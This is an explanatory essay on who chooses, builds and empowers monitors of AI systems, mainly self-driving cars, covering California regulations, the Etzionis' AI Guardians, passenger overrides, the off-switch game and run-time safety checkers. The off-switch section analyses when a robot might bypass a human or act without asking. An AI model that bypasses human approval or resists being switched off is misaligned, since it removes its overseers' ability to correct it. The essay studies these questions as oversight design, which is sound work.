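# Who chooses the monitor of an AI system, and how far the monitor may intervene

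## What it means to choose a monitor and give it authority

Software now drives cars, reads medical scans and writes computer code, and it makes mistakes. One common safeguard is a monitor, which is a second program, a person or an organisation that checks what the software does and, in some arrangements, stops it. Somebody has to decide to have a monitor, choose it, build it, staff it and read what it sends. Somebody also has to decide how much it may do without approval.

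A robotaxi, which is driven by software with nobody in the driver's seat, might be carrying a passenger down a street with a limit of 25 miles an hour when the software misreads a sign and starts accelerating towards 35. A separate program on board compares the car's speed with a map of speed limits and raises an alarm. The company that wrote the driving software may have chosen to install this program, or a public authority may have refused to license the car without it. The alarm may go to the passenger, an employee in a distant office, or the police. The person who receives it may not have the power to stop the car. The passenger may have no brake pedal, and the employee may have a button that halts the taxi or only a telephone line to someone who has one.

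### Watching and acting

The operational AI is the system that does the work, here the driving software. The monitor is whatever program, person or body checks it during use. A monitor can be as simple as a speedometer, which measures speed without changing it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses this example because a speedometer gauges speed better than a driver's senses do.

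Manheim and Homewood complain that laws and standards on "human oversight" of AI often blur the difference between watching a system and acting on it. Control, in the sense they take from the management literature, means observing a system and being able to act on it directly, by starting, limiting or ending what it does. People exercise control before or during operation. Oversight is more indirect. People review what happened afterwards, or work at the level of policy and management, and they may or may not intervene. Oversight can reveal a failure, lead to a later correction, or give a firm a reason to be more careful next time. But to prevent the harm, Manheim and Homewood argue, oversight has to lead to an act of control somewhere.

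The alarm in the taxi doesn't quite fit this scheme, because it sounds during the trip, as control would, but does nothing to the car. Manheim and Homewood class arrangements in which nobody watches continuously but an alert brings a person in as preventive oversight. Control begins only when that person acts, which may be too late. At 25 miles an hour a car covers about 37 feet every second, so if an employee needs five seconds to notice an alarm and understand it, the taxi has gone about 180 feet farther before the employee acts. Manheim and Homewood's list of ways control fails includes harm that arrives faster than the supervisor can understand and react.

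Whether something counts as a monitor also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe this as a line plus an overseer who rejects bad products, or as a single system with internal control. Similarly, a speed-checking program connected to a car's brakes can be described as part of the car or as a monitor of the driving software, and the second description makes it easier to remember that somebody chose the program.

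Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define the terms differently and treat both monitoring and intervening as parts of oversight. Monitoring is the continuing observation of a system against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. Intervening includes correcting an output, halting a process, passing a decision upwards, redesigning the system and even just flagging a case. The line between reporting and acting is therefore not sharp, and a finer scale than "watch" and "act" is useful. They also insist that a right to intervene is of little use alone. The overseer also needs skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation and an action that would actually help. Without these, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

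### How a driverless car drives and stops

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while switched on, with or without a person in the driver's seat. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, defines that task as steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what is on it and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The term ADS covers Levels 3, 4 and 5 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' automation scale. Of these, only Level 3 systems rely on a person in the driver's seat who can take the wheel on request. Every system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, hours and other conditions for which its makers designed it.

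When the system fails in a way that affects its driving, or the car leaves its operational design domain, either a person takes over or the car has to reach a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Some risk remains, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is itself a hazard. Manheim and Homewood also point out that a car that pulls over and waits for instructions depends on an observer to notice that something is wrong. There may be no such observer on a delivery run with nobody inside.

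None of this helps much with the speeding taxi, because software that has misread a sign may not detect any failure, and then nothing triggers a stop.

### The parties

The developer designs and updates the operational AI. Vehicle law usually speaks of the manufacturer, and in California that word also takes in a firm that adds self-driving equipment to an existing car. The owner holds the car and answers for keeping it. The operator runs it from day to day. The user is whoever the system serves at a given moment, so in a taxi the passenger. (Californian law uses "end user" in another sense, for a registered owner or lessee other than the manufacturer. A passenger there is an occupant who may summon the car and enter a destination but has no part in operating it.)

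The state includes a licensing department, the police, the fire service and local emergency officials. An independent third party is anyone outside both the state and the companies with a stake in the car, such as an auditor or a testing institute. Third parties have a modest role in California, where the DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews a manufacturer's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

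One party can fill several of these roles. A robotaxi company may write the software, own the cars and run the service. If it sells the same car to a family, the family becomes the owner, while the company, as developer, keeps sending updates to a car it no longer owns. Gaube and colleagues similarly observe that in hospitals, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic program and corrects its errors is both its user and one of its overseers.

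### Six powers over a monitor

Deciding who has authority over a monitor means assigning six powers: requiring a monitor, choosing it, building it, running it, receiving its reports and switching it off.

The state can require a monitor. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers cars that have left the testing stage, requires a manufacturer that wants to run cars without a driver to certify that it has a system for continuously monitoring each car's status and functionality, along with the communication link to it. The manufacturer still chooses the monitor, and it describes to the DMV how it will do the monitoring and what types of data it will monitor. Because the requirement does not single out speed, it may be up to the company whether a program like the one in the taxi exists at all.

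Building the speed checker is another separate task. The company could write the checker itself or buy it from a supplier, and the checker could even be one of the "AI Guardians" that Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni proposed in 2016. Running the checker means keeping it working and staffing the desk that receives its alarms. The company could hire a contractor to do this.

Suppose the taxi does reach 35 and a police officer, who is now a monitor too, sees it. Since 1 July 2026, Californian officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receipt,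 or within 24 if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. In that case the regulator may well learn of the offence from the company whose car committed it, though a company that does not forward the notice in time risks its permit. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends copies to both the manufacturer and the DMV. The DMV reviews the incident and decides on a remedy. The repair is left to the manufacturer, which a department spokesman, quoted in the Miami Herald, called "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

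People can have good reasons to switch the monitor off and let the car keep driving without it. An alarm that sounds at every out-of-date map entry wears out the staff who answer it, and a program that brakes for no reason endangers the car behind. In California, the manufacturer's certification covers the whole time a car operates with no driver in the seat, so the company has no right to stop monitoring halfway through a driverless trip, though its engineers may still be able to.

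If one company runs the monitor and alone receives its reports, outsiders never hear of an alarm that the company prefers to ignore. Dividing these powers creates a different risk, that nobody takes responsibility. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to the use of AI in hiring, where two people both had the formal job of overseeing it.

### Six steps of intervention authority

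Intervention authority is what a monitor may do on its own. If the speed checker can only sound an alarm, and an employee then halts the taxi, the checker has authority to report and the employee has authority to take over. Intervention authority can be ranked in six steps from weakest to strongest, and the California rules give a driving example of each.

1. Record. The monitor keeps data for others to look at later. Every self-driving car in commercial service must carry a device that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that nobody can overwrite, and the data must survive for three years.

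2. Report. The monitor tells someone. Each quarter a manufacturer reports to the DMV on the occasions when its Level 4 and 5 cars became immobilised, and it files a report even when there were none.

3. Advise. A remote assistant, a person somewhere else, gives the car information or a revised goal when it meets a situation that it cannot manage, say a lorry across the lane. The car's own software goes on driving.

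4. Withhold permission. The operational AI may not begin, or may not continue, until the monitor agrees. When traffic law changes, the manufacturer must update its software to match, and it must not let a privately owned car drive itself on public roads until that car has the update.

5. Take over. The monitor's command replaces the decision of the operational AI, which makes it an override. A remote driver who steers and brakes from a distance is doing this. So is a firefighter who uses an override system to move a car away from a hydrant, if the car has one.

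6. Withdraw from service. The DMV can suspend or revoke a manufacturer's permit. It normally gives 30 days' written notice, but where it finds an imminent hazard it can act at once, and a request for a hearing does not put such an order on hold.

Real powers do not always fit a single step. A remote assistant can prompt the car to seek a minimal risk condition, which is more than advice but less than driving. Emergency officials can declare an area closed, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This withholds permission only for certain streets. Withdrawal can also be partial. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the restrictions the department may impose, so a company with speeding taxis might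 keep its permit but no longer be allowed on faster roads.

The harm a mistake does depends on how far the monitor may intervene. With the misread sign, a checker that may only report leaves the taxi at 35 until somebody reads the report and acts. But a monitor can also make a false intervention, which means intervening when there is no danger or misjudging where the danger lies. California requires driving software to follow traffic law except where a departure is necessary to make the car's occupants or other road users safer. Suppose the taxi has read the sign correctly and is accelerating to get clear of a lorry that has lost its brakes, but the checker detects only that the taxi is doing 35 in a 25 zone. A checker that may only report gives someone a needless report to read, while one that may take over brakes the taxi in front of the lorry.

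## The 2016 proposal for AI Guardians

In 2016, Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at George Washington University, and his son Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published three papers about keeping self-driving cars and other machines within the law and the values of their users. They divided AI into operational programs and oversight programs, and called the oversight programs AI Guardians.

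One case in *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) is a 2015 traffic stop, in which a Californian policeman pulled over a Google self-driving car for driving so slowly that it impeded traffic. Etzioni and Etzioni asked whom he could have cited: the passenger, the owner, the programmer or the car's computer. California police now address notices of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The stop also shows why it matters what a monitor checks, because a program that only compared the car's speed with the legal limit would have found nothing wrong.

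### Why software should oversee software

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) begins its argument with three properties of operational AI. Such systems keep learning after release, so they may stray from their programmers' guidelines. A self-driving car might detect that human drivers break the speed limit and begin to do the same. No person could follow all these changes as they happen and judge whether each one is legal.

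Such systems are also opaque. A company may keep an algorithm secret, the public may lack the skill to understand it, or so many programmers or so much machine learning may have gone into it that even the people who wrote it cannot follow it. *Keeping AI Legal* gives the example of a bank that refuses loans to Black applicants but lends to white applicants whose credit scores are no better. The bank answers that a program made the decisions, and that the bank had barred it from using race or any proxy for race, such as a zip code. A court would want to know whether the bank had secretly given other instructions, or whether the program had found in its data that race was an efficient substitute for class, education and geography. The Etzionis doubted that any human expert could tell by reading the program, which keeps no record of its steps, so they wanted a second program to examine it.

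The remaining property is autonomy, meaning that these systems make many choices on their own. The Etzionis' example was automatic emergency braking, which stops a car without the driver's input and which drew complaints about sudden stops for no good reason. But an emergency brake is more like a monitor than like the system being monitored, so the complaints count against Guardians at least as much as for them.

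People who cannot understand the operational program may not be able to understand the Guardian either. The Etzionis replied that a Guardian need not be as clever as the system it oversees. They compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring it protects and quite reliable. This reply works for a speed checker, which needs only the car's speed and the speed limit. It works less well for the bank, because a program that has to establish why another program refused a loan must deal with all the complexity that the human expert could not understand.

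### The monitor that rides along, and other Guardians

The most important Guardian for cars is the AI Monitor, which would "come along for the ride". It would continuously check the speed limit and the distance to other cars, with or without a passenger, so that the car's learning does not lead it to break the law. The Etzionis did not say what the monitor would do to a speeding car. They wanted Guardians to bring straying systems "back in compliance", which seems to require authority to take over or at least to withhold permission. Yet they also said that oversight should not be "strong", because operational systems need latitude to apply what they learn, even though never letting a car exceed the speed limit is strong oversight by most standards.

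The 2016 proposal also sketches several other Guardians more briefly. An interrogator would find out why a system acted as it did. If a bank's program called in a cancer patient's loan, the interrogator would determine whether the program had used illegally obtained hospital records or had inferred the illness from purchases of a wig, soap and vitamins. An auditor would check whether financial planning software steers customers towards products in which its developers have a stake. An enforcer would warn a military contractor if hackers kept breaking into its computers. If the contractor ignored the warnings, the enforcer would alert its clients or suspend its clearance. The enforcer would thus have the authority to take a firm out of service, as California's DMV can do with self-driving cars.

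Ethics bots deal with choices that the law leaves open, such as whether a car should save fuel, keep to the slower lanes when children are aboard, or wake a passenger when it detects an accident. A bot would infer a person's moral preferences from their records and past behaviour, much as advertisers infer what people want to buy, and then instruct the car. *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2017) gives the example of a bot that finds that someone buys recycled paper, drives a Prius and donates to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and so has the car turn off its engine at stops. The Etzionis preferred this to asking people directly, because most users accept the default once they face more than a few choices. The bot could not order the car to speed past a school, because the law forbids it. The bot guides the car more than it checks it, so it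 is a monitor only in a loose sense. The Etzionis described ethics bots as a research agenda.

### Whether cars learn on the road

The case for an onboard monitor depends heavily on the claim that each car keeps learning after its release. *Keeping AI Legal* concludes that nobody can test and certify a self-driving car beforehand and then leave it unmonitored, because its guidance system will change as it drives.

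The evidence that cars decide to speed when they learn that other cars do is thin. The Etzionis cite a 2014 BBC report titled "Google's Driverless Cars Designed to Exceed Speed Limit", but the title suggests that Google's engineers made the decision, not that the cars picked up the habit in traffic. The Etzionis repeated the claim in 2017 in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. There they added the example of a Tesla that crashed in Florida in 2016 and killed its occupant while travelling nine miles an hour over the limit. They give no evidence that this car had learned to speed, and its driver or programmers could have set the speed. *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* also describes a car from the chipmaker Nvidia, but that car learned from 72 hours of human driving before it could drive itself.

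Developers generally update today's self-driving cars centrally. They gather data from many cars, train and test a new version of the software, and send it to the fleet. California's rule that manufacturers must update their software when traffic law changes fits this arrangement. The rule would be an odd way to govern cars that rewrote their own driving from day to day, though it doesn't prove that no car ever adjusts itself on the road.

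Central releases weaken the argument for a monitor because the developer or a regulator can test a version before the public rides in cars that run it. But a mistake in a release also reaches every car at once, which strengthens the argument. Opacity and autonomy remain problems however the software changes, and a car whose software never changes can still misread a sign. Central releases may matter more for who controls the monitor. If the monitor arrives in the same release as the driving software, the developer can change both overnight, and a monitor that sounded an alarm at 26 miles an hour one day may not sound it until 36 the next.

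### Who would choose the Guardians

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* divides the choice of monitor among several parties. Programmers would install some Guardians at the request of owners and users, who, the Etzionis supposed, would not want their cars to go faster and faster. Courts and law enforcement authorities would employ others, for instance to determine who is liable for an accident and whether anyone intended it. Ethics bots would follow the values of the user and disregard those of the owner, the programmer and the government. People would have the final say over all these programs. The Etzionis argued that those who build and employ AI "should serve as the ultimate authority" over its design, operation and oversight because they have to answer for its programming and use.

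This is partly reasonable, because a company that pays for crashes has a reason to want a monitor that prevents them, and it knows its software better than any outsider does. But monitoring can also cost the company money. A log of alarms can become evidence in a lawsuit or a reason to suspend a permit, and slower taxis complete fewer trips. A company with final authority over oversight can set the alarm threshold high or keep the log short.

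The Etzionis wanted Guardians to verify that a system has not strayed unduly from its programmers' guidelines. But if the programmers of the car in the BBC report decided that it may exceed the speed limit, a Guardian that checks the car against their guidelines will find no fault. The Guardian would have to check the car against the law, which the Etzionis also wanted, and somebody other than the programmers would have to confirm that the Guardian does so.

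Some of the Etzionis' examples fit badly with giving builders the final say. An auditor that looks for the hidden interests of a program's developers is of little use if those developers choose and run it. *Keeping AI Legal* holds that Guardians are less likely than human inspectors to violate privacy or trade secrets, because they have no motives of their own. That may be true, but the people who choose a Guardian and set its thresholds do have motives. The builder and the user may also be strangers. A family that buys a self-driving car may be held responsible for what it does, but can hardly inspect the monitor inside. A pedestrian in front of the car is neither its builder nor its user.

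The Etzionis can be read more charitably. They were mainly arguing that people should have final authority over machines, and they may not have meant that companies should have it over the public. They wanted governments to require Guardians for surveillance programs. In *Experts*, an undated R Street Institute article about AI in medical care, one of the Etzionis answers the question of who makes ethical decisions with "the legislature decides". On this reading, builders have authority within limits set by a legislature. The legislature, or an agency acting for it, would need to require the monitor and see enough of its reports to know whether the limits are being followed.

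In Issues in Science and Technology, the Etzionis suggested that Guardians would acquire reputations, as human auditors do, and that a third layer of programs could oversee the second, though they did not claim to have solved the old problem of who guards the guardians. Caleb Watney, a technology policy associate at the R Street Institute, proposed making the Guardians' inputs and functions public, so that "everyone watches the watcher". Publication would let an outsider discover an alarm threshold of 36 miles an hour, but not whether the company acts on the alarms. If the Guardian is a product of machine learning, its published code may also be as hard to read as the bank's.

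In *Eyes on AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), a scholar at the Hastings Center and Yale's bioethics centre replied more critically to the 2017 article. The scholar objected that the Etzionis gave the false impression that AI will need very little regulation, and called for standards, testing, oversight and enforcement to make industry act responsibly. But the scholar also thought existing government approaches inadequate and expected governance to rely increasingly on the industry's own standards and oversight, which would leave much of the conflict of interest in place.

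### Lock or override?

*Keeping AI Legal* discusses whether the people inside a self-driving car should be able to overrule it. If they see others trapped in a burning car at the roadside, they need an override to stop and help, because their car would otherwise drive on. They might also want to slow down to enjoy the scenery, or to exceed the speed limit on the way to a hospital.

Drunk or angry passengers, though, could use the override to speed. The Etzionis quote the economist Joshua Gans for this side of the dispute, from his post *Who should control your car's software* (2015) on the blog Digitopoly. Gans was writing about whether owners should be able to reprogram their cars, which is a different question. His main concern was externalities, the effects of a choice on people other than the one who makes it. If society wants cars to save as many lives as possible in a crash, and owners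 would rather save themselves, somebody has to keep owners from changing the program. He added that self-driving cars have to work together to reach their potential, so each must be able to predict what the others will do, and that an altered car is hard to tell from a faulty one.

However, Gans did not end up favouring locks. He was responding to the writer Cory Doctorow's argument in the Guardian newspaper that people can easily break any digital lock, and that a lock also gives a more sophisticated intruder a way to shut the owner out. Gans concluded that if Doctorow is right, it is best to leave control with individuals, though self-driving cars may then bring smaller safety gains than technologists hope. His reasoning applies only partly to a passenger's override. New software can change how a car drives for years without anyone noticing, while an override may last a few minutes and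 the car can record it, but a speeding car is equally dangerous to a pedestrian in both cases.

The Etzionis answered that free societies rarely forbid people to modify the tools they own, and mostly punish misuse afterwards. Punishment comes too late for a pedestrian run over by a drunk passenger who had overridden the car, but the Etzionis also offered a compromise. People could override the car at will, and a program would assess each override. If someone then drove dangerously, the program would steer the car to the side of the road and stop it. The Etzionis conceded that the programs of their day might not be able to do this.

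Suppose two people take over their cars and reach 45 miles an hour in a 25 zone. One is a woman whose husband is in the car having a heart attack, and the other is a man who is drunk. The program may have no way to tell why each is speeding. It can measure whether a car weaves or follows others too closely, so it may let the woman go on and stop the man, which is roughly what the compromise calls for. But if she is frightened and weaves too, the program stops her car at the roadside with her husband still in it. Somebody has to decide beforehand how much weaving is too much, and the compromise doesn't specify who. For road rage, the Etzionis suggested elsewhere that users could decide for themselves by setting an ethics bot in advance to refuse the override, but the people who most need that setting may be the least likely to choose it.

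*Keeping AI Legal* ends with the hope that every smart machine will have an easily found off-switch for both its operational and its oversight programs. This appears to contradict a compromise in which a program may overrule the passenger, and footnote 53 offers a way to reconcile the two. As long as a person drives the car, its monitor oversees the driving. The person can escape both programs by idling the car or no longer using it, but may not switch off only the monitor and keep driving.

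California's requirement that monitoring last for an entire driverless trip follows a similar rule. The rule is harder to apply at 60 miles an hour on a motorway, where nobody can stop using the car until it finds somewhere to stop. The Etzionis themselves departed from the rule a year later, writing in Issues in Science and Technology that people should be able to shut down oversight systems as well as operational ones. One of their examples was letting a driverless car speed when its passenger is seriously ill.

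### The off-switch game

A program that overrules some human commands and accepts others needs a rule for deciding which to overrule. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out such a rule for a very simple game between one person and one robot. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth an amount U to the person, who acts on that value, but the robot knows only how likely different values of U are. The robot's sole aim is to maximize the value to the person.

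Suppose the robot assigns a 60 per cent probability to the action being worth +10 and a 40 per cent probability to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the person is rational, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting.

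The result changes if the person sometimes errs. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice in a fraction e of cases, whichever choice is right. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if the person errs in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. So where a good and a bad outcome matter equally, a machine should defer to a person who is less likely to be wrong than it is.

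Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model of error, in which people choose wrongly less often when more is at stake. They also assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and E[π′(U)] is the average rate at which that probability rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that the person reverses what the robot would otherwise have done. The robot should wait when Δ is greater than zero. The case for waiting is stronger when the robot is more uncertain, or when the person's decisions track the action's real value more closely. Waiting loses its advantage if the robot already has strong grounds for one course and the person often reverses it at random.

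Their example is a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, the toddler has poor judgement, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off-switch. Similarly, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

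Making a machine doubt everything does not make it useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the effect of making a robot more uncertain about its customer's wishes than the evidence warrants. Past a certain point, the robot has more reason to wait but produces less value, and it loses more value when it has more actions to choose from. Milli and colleagues find a similar trade-off when a person gives a robot a series of orders. A robot with a correct model of a fallible person does better by acting on what it infers the person wants than by following every order. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now, because real models of human preferences will almost certainly contain mistakes. For the Etzionis' compromise, this advice would mean overruling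 a passenger only when the danger is plain.

Later work has relaxed some of the original game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot may have and any pattern of human error, arguing that the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows.

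In their example, a user wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the program knows which version the deletion code suits. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, because it crashes the old system. All four combinations are equally likely. If the program always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. If the program runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the program does better by sometimes not asking, even though the user is perfectly rational.

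A car and its passenger may each know something the other does not. The car may detect a cyclist the passenger cannot see, while the passenger knows that her husband is ill. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. If the person knows less than that, giving them more information sometimes, counterintuitively, makes it best for the machine to defer less. They also note that the original result holds only if asking the person has no drawback, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022. A moving car does not meet this condition, because asking takes time.

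The game has another limit when a designer applies it to traffic. Its robot serves only one person and there is nobody else to harm, so Gans's externalities do not arise. A passenger who is late for a train may correctly judge that speeding is good for him, and a car that followed the game's rule would let him speed.

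## The onboard checker that can overrule the driving software

An onboard program can protect the people outside the car, whom the off-switch game leaves out, if someone gives it limits to enforce and the authority to overrule the driving software. The taxi's speed checker could then slow the taxi instead of only sounding an alarm. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call this method run-time assurance in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A simple part that engineers can verify watches a complicated part that they can't, such as a neural network or a human pilot, and changes any unsafe commands it gives.

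Engineers want such a checker because testing alone cannot establish that the complicated driving software is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the arithmetic for airliners, whose critical systems may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Testers would therefore need around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century, and a software update would put the result in doubt. A checker can stay the same while the driving software changes, so engineers need not verify it again after every update unless the update also changes the checker.

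### How the Simplex design works

Simplex is a common form of run-time assurance, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller drives the car. It may be as complex and adaptive as its developers like, because the design does not rely on it for safety. A high-assurance controller is the backup. It can keep the car safe, but the ride may be slow or uncomfortable. A decision module, the checker, determines which of the two has control.

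Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles an hour, and a stopped lorry blocks the lane ahead. The driving software proposes to carry on for another tenth of a second. The checker calculates where the car would then be and whether the backup could still stop it in time. If so, the proposal goes through unchanged; otherwise, the backup brakes now. The driving software can regain control once the car has room to spare again.

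The checker must act before the car breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates admissible states, in which the system is within all its limits, from recoverable states, from which the backup can keep it within them. Every recoverable state is also admissible, and a car that starts in a recoverable state with the backup in control stays in recoverable states.

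If the backup brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 15²/(2 × 4), or about 28.1 metres, to stop. At 30 metres from the lorry the car is recoverable, and at 25 metres it is admissible but no longer recoverable. Because the car covers 1.5 metres between checks, the checker has to add that distance as a margin and switch to the backup once the car is less than about 29.6 metres from the lorry.

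A backup that could brake at 8 metres per second squared would need only 14 metres to stop, so the checker could wait much longer before overriding the driving software. Whoever chooses the backup therefore also affects how often the checker intervenes. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the related point that Simplex succeeds only if the switching rule is safe without giving up too much performance. If the rule switches at the slightest doubt, the backup drives the car most of the time.

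The checker does not need the driving software's reasons for proposing an action. This supports the Etzionis' comparison of a Guardian with a circuit breaker, at least for limits as plain as a stopping distance. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the software it monitors.

*SafetyNet* (2021) reports that adding a fallback layer to a planner that had learned to drive from data cut collisions in simulation by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent. Uncomfortable braking fell by 92 per cent, so an intervention can be gentler than the plan it replaces. The fallback's main triggers included plans that left the drivable surface or ran into the predicted path of another road user. However, passive behaviour rose by 29.5 per cent, because the car drove more conservatively. If a car hesitates too long at a junction, the drivers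 behind it may do something rash.

### Who chose the checkers in today's cars

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer onboard the company's robotaxis that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo built this layer with AI too, using techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is not a simple checker like the one in the Simplex design. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assuredly guarded only if its guard uses no AI, either to perceive the world or to act on it. Waymo's layer therefore doesn't meet their standard, whereas a geofence that uses ordinary navigation to keep a drone inside a permitted block of air does.

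Waymo chose to add the layer and decides what it checks. In its post, Waymo calls the choice non-negotiable but doesn't give the numerical limits or say how often the layer rejects a path. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, explained in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, and found that they did not meet its safety bar. Axios observed that the standards Waymo wants regulators to embrace also favour a company with a long head start. A public requirement for a separate checker could still be sensible, but Waymo is not a neutral adviser on what the requirement should contain.

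A supplier and a carmaker split the choice of monitor in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Nvidia, the chipmaker, supplies driving software in which an end-to-end AI system does the core driving while a conventional safety system runs beside it. The car offers Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver still has to supervise. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns the car to the simpler, conventional system when the AI is not very confident. This resembles the Simplex switch, but the test he described is based on the AI's confidence. A switch that relied on confidence alone might not stop the taxi that misread its sign.

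Mercedes-Benz chose this arrangement by choosing Nvidia. According to *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, a post by Nvidia executive Kani, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland examined part of the arrangement, assessing the software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. The post does not say what limits the onboard evaluator enforces.

Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driving systems, has a scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, whose three parts match those of Simplex. Unlike Waymo and Nvidia, Mobileye argues that regulators should define some of the limits. It gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on an electric bike might ride out at any moment. The safest car would drive so slowly that it blocked traffic, which no human driver does. Mobileye thinks the public authorities wherever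 the cars operate should decide how much risk is reasonable.

### A limit with numbers in it

Mobileye's way of writing such limits down is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced. RSS does not try to predict what other drivers will do. It supposes that they will do the worst that is reasonable, and a few adjustable numbers define what counts as reasonable. For one car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

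d = vr·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (vr + a·ρ)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here vr is the speed of the rear car and vf the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The remaining symbols stand for braking: bmin is the least that the rear car will apply once it responds, and bmax is the most that the front car might apply.

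Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and a, bmin and bmax are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up. During the half second before it responds, the rear car travels 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres and reaches 16 metres per second. It then needs 16²/8 = 32 metres to stop. The front car stops in 15²/16, or about 14.06 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 7.75 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres.

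The two-second rule that many drivers learn would give a gap of 30 metres at 15 metres per second. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* uses a formula to set the minimum gap. If the car comes closer than that, it brakes until it has restored the gap or stopped.

The result depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If bmin is 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to about 15 metres. The car can then follow more closely and fit into denser traffic, but it must brake harder in an emergency. It has to be able to do this on a wet road, and the driver behind has to be able to react. A regulator that set bmin would have real power over the checker without building or running it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, say that the provider should be transparent about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.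 If a company publishes its value of bmin, a regulator can object to it, though the company may still make the final choice.

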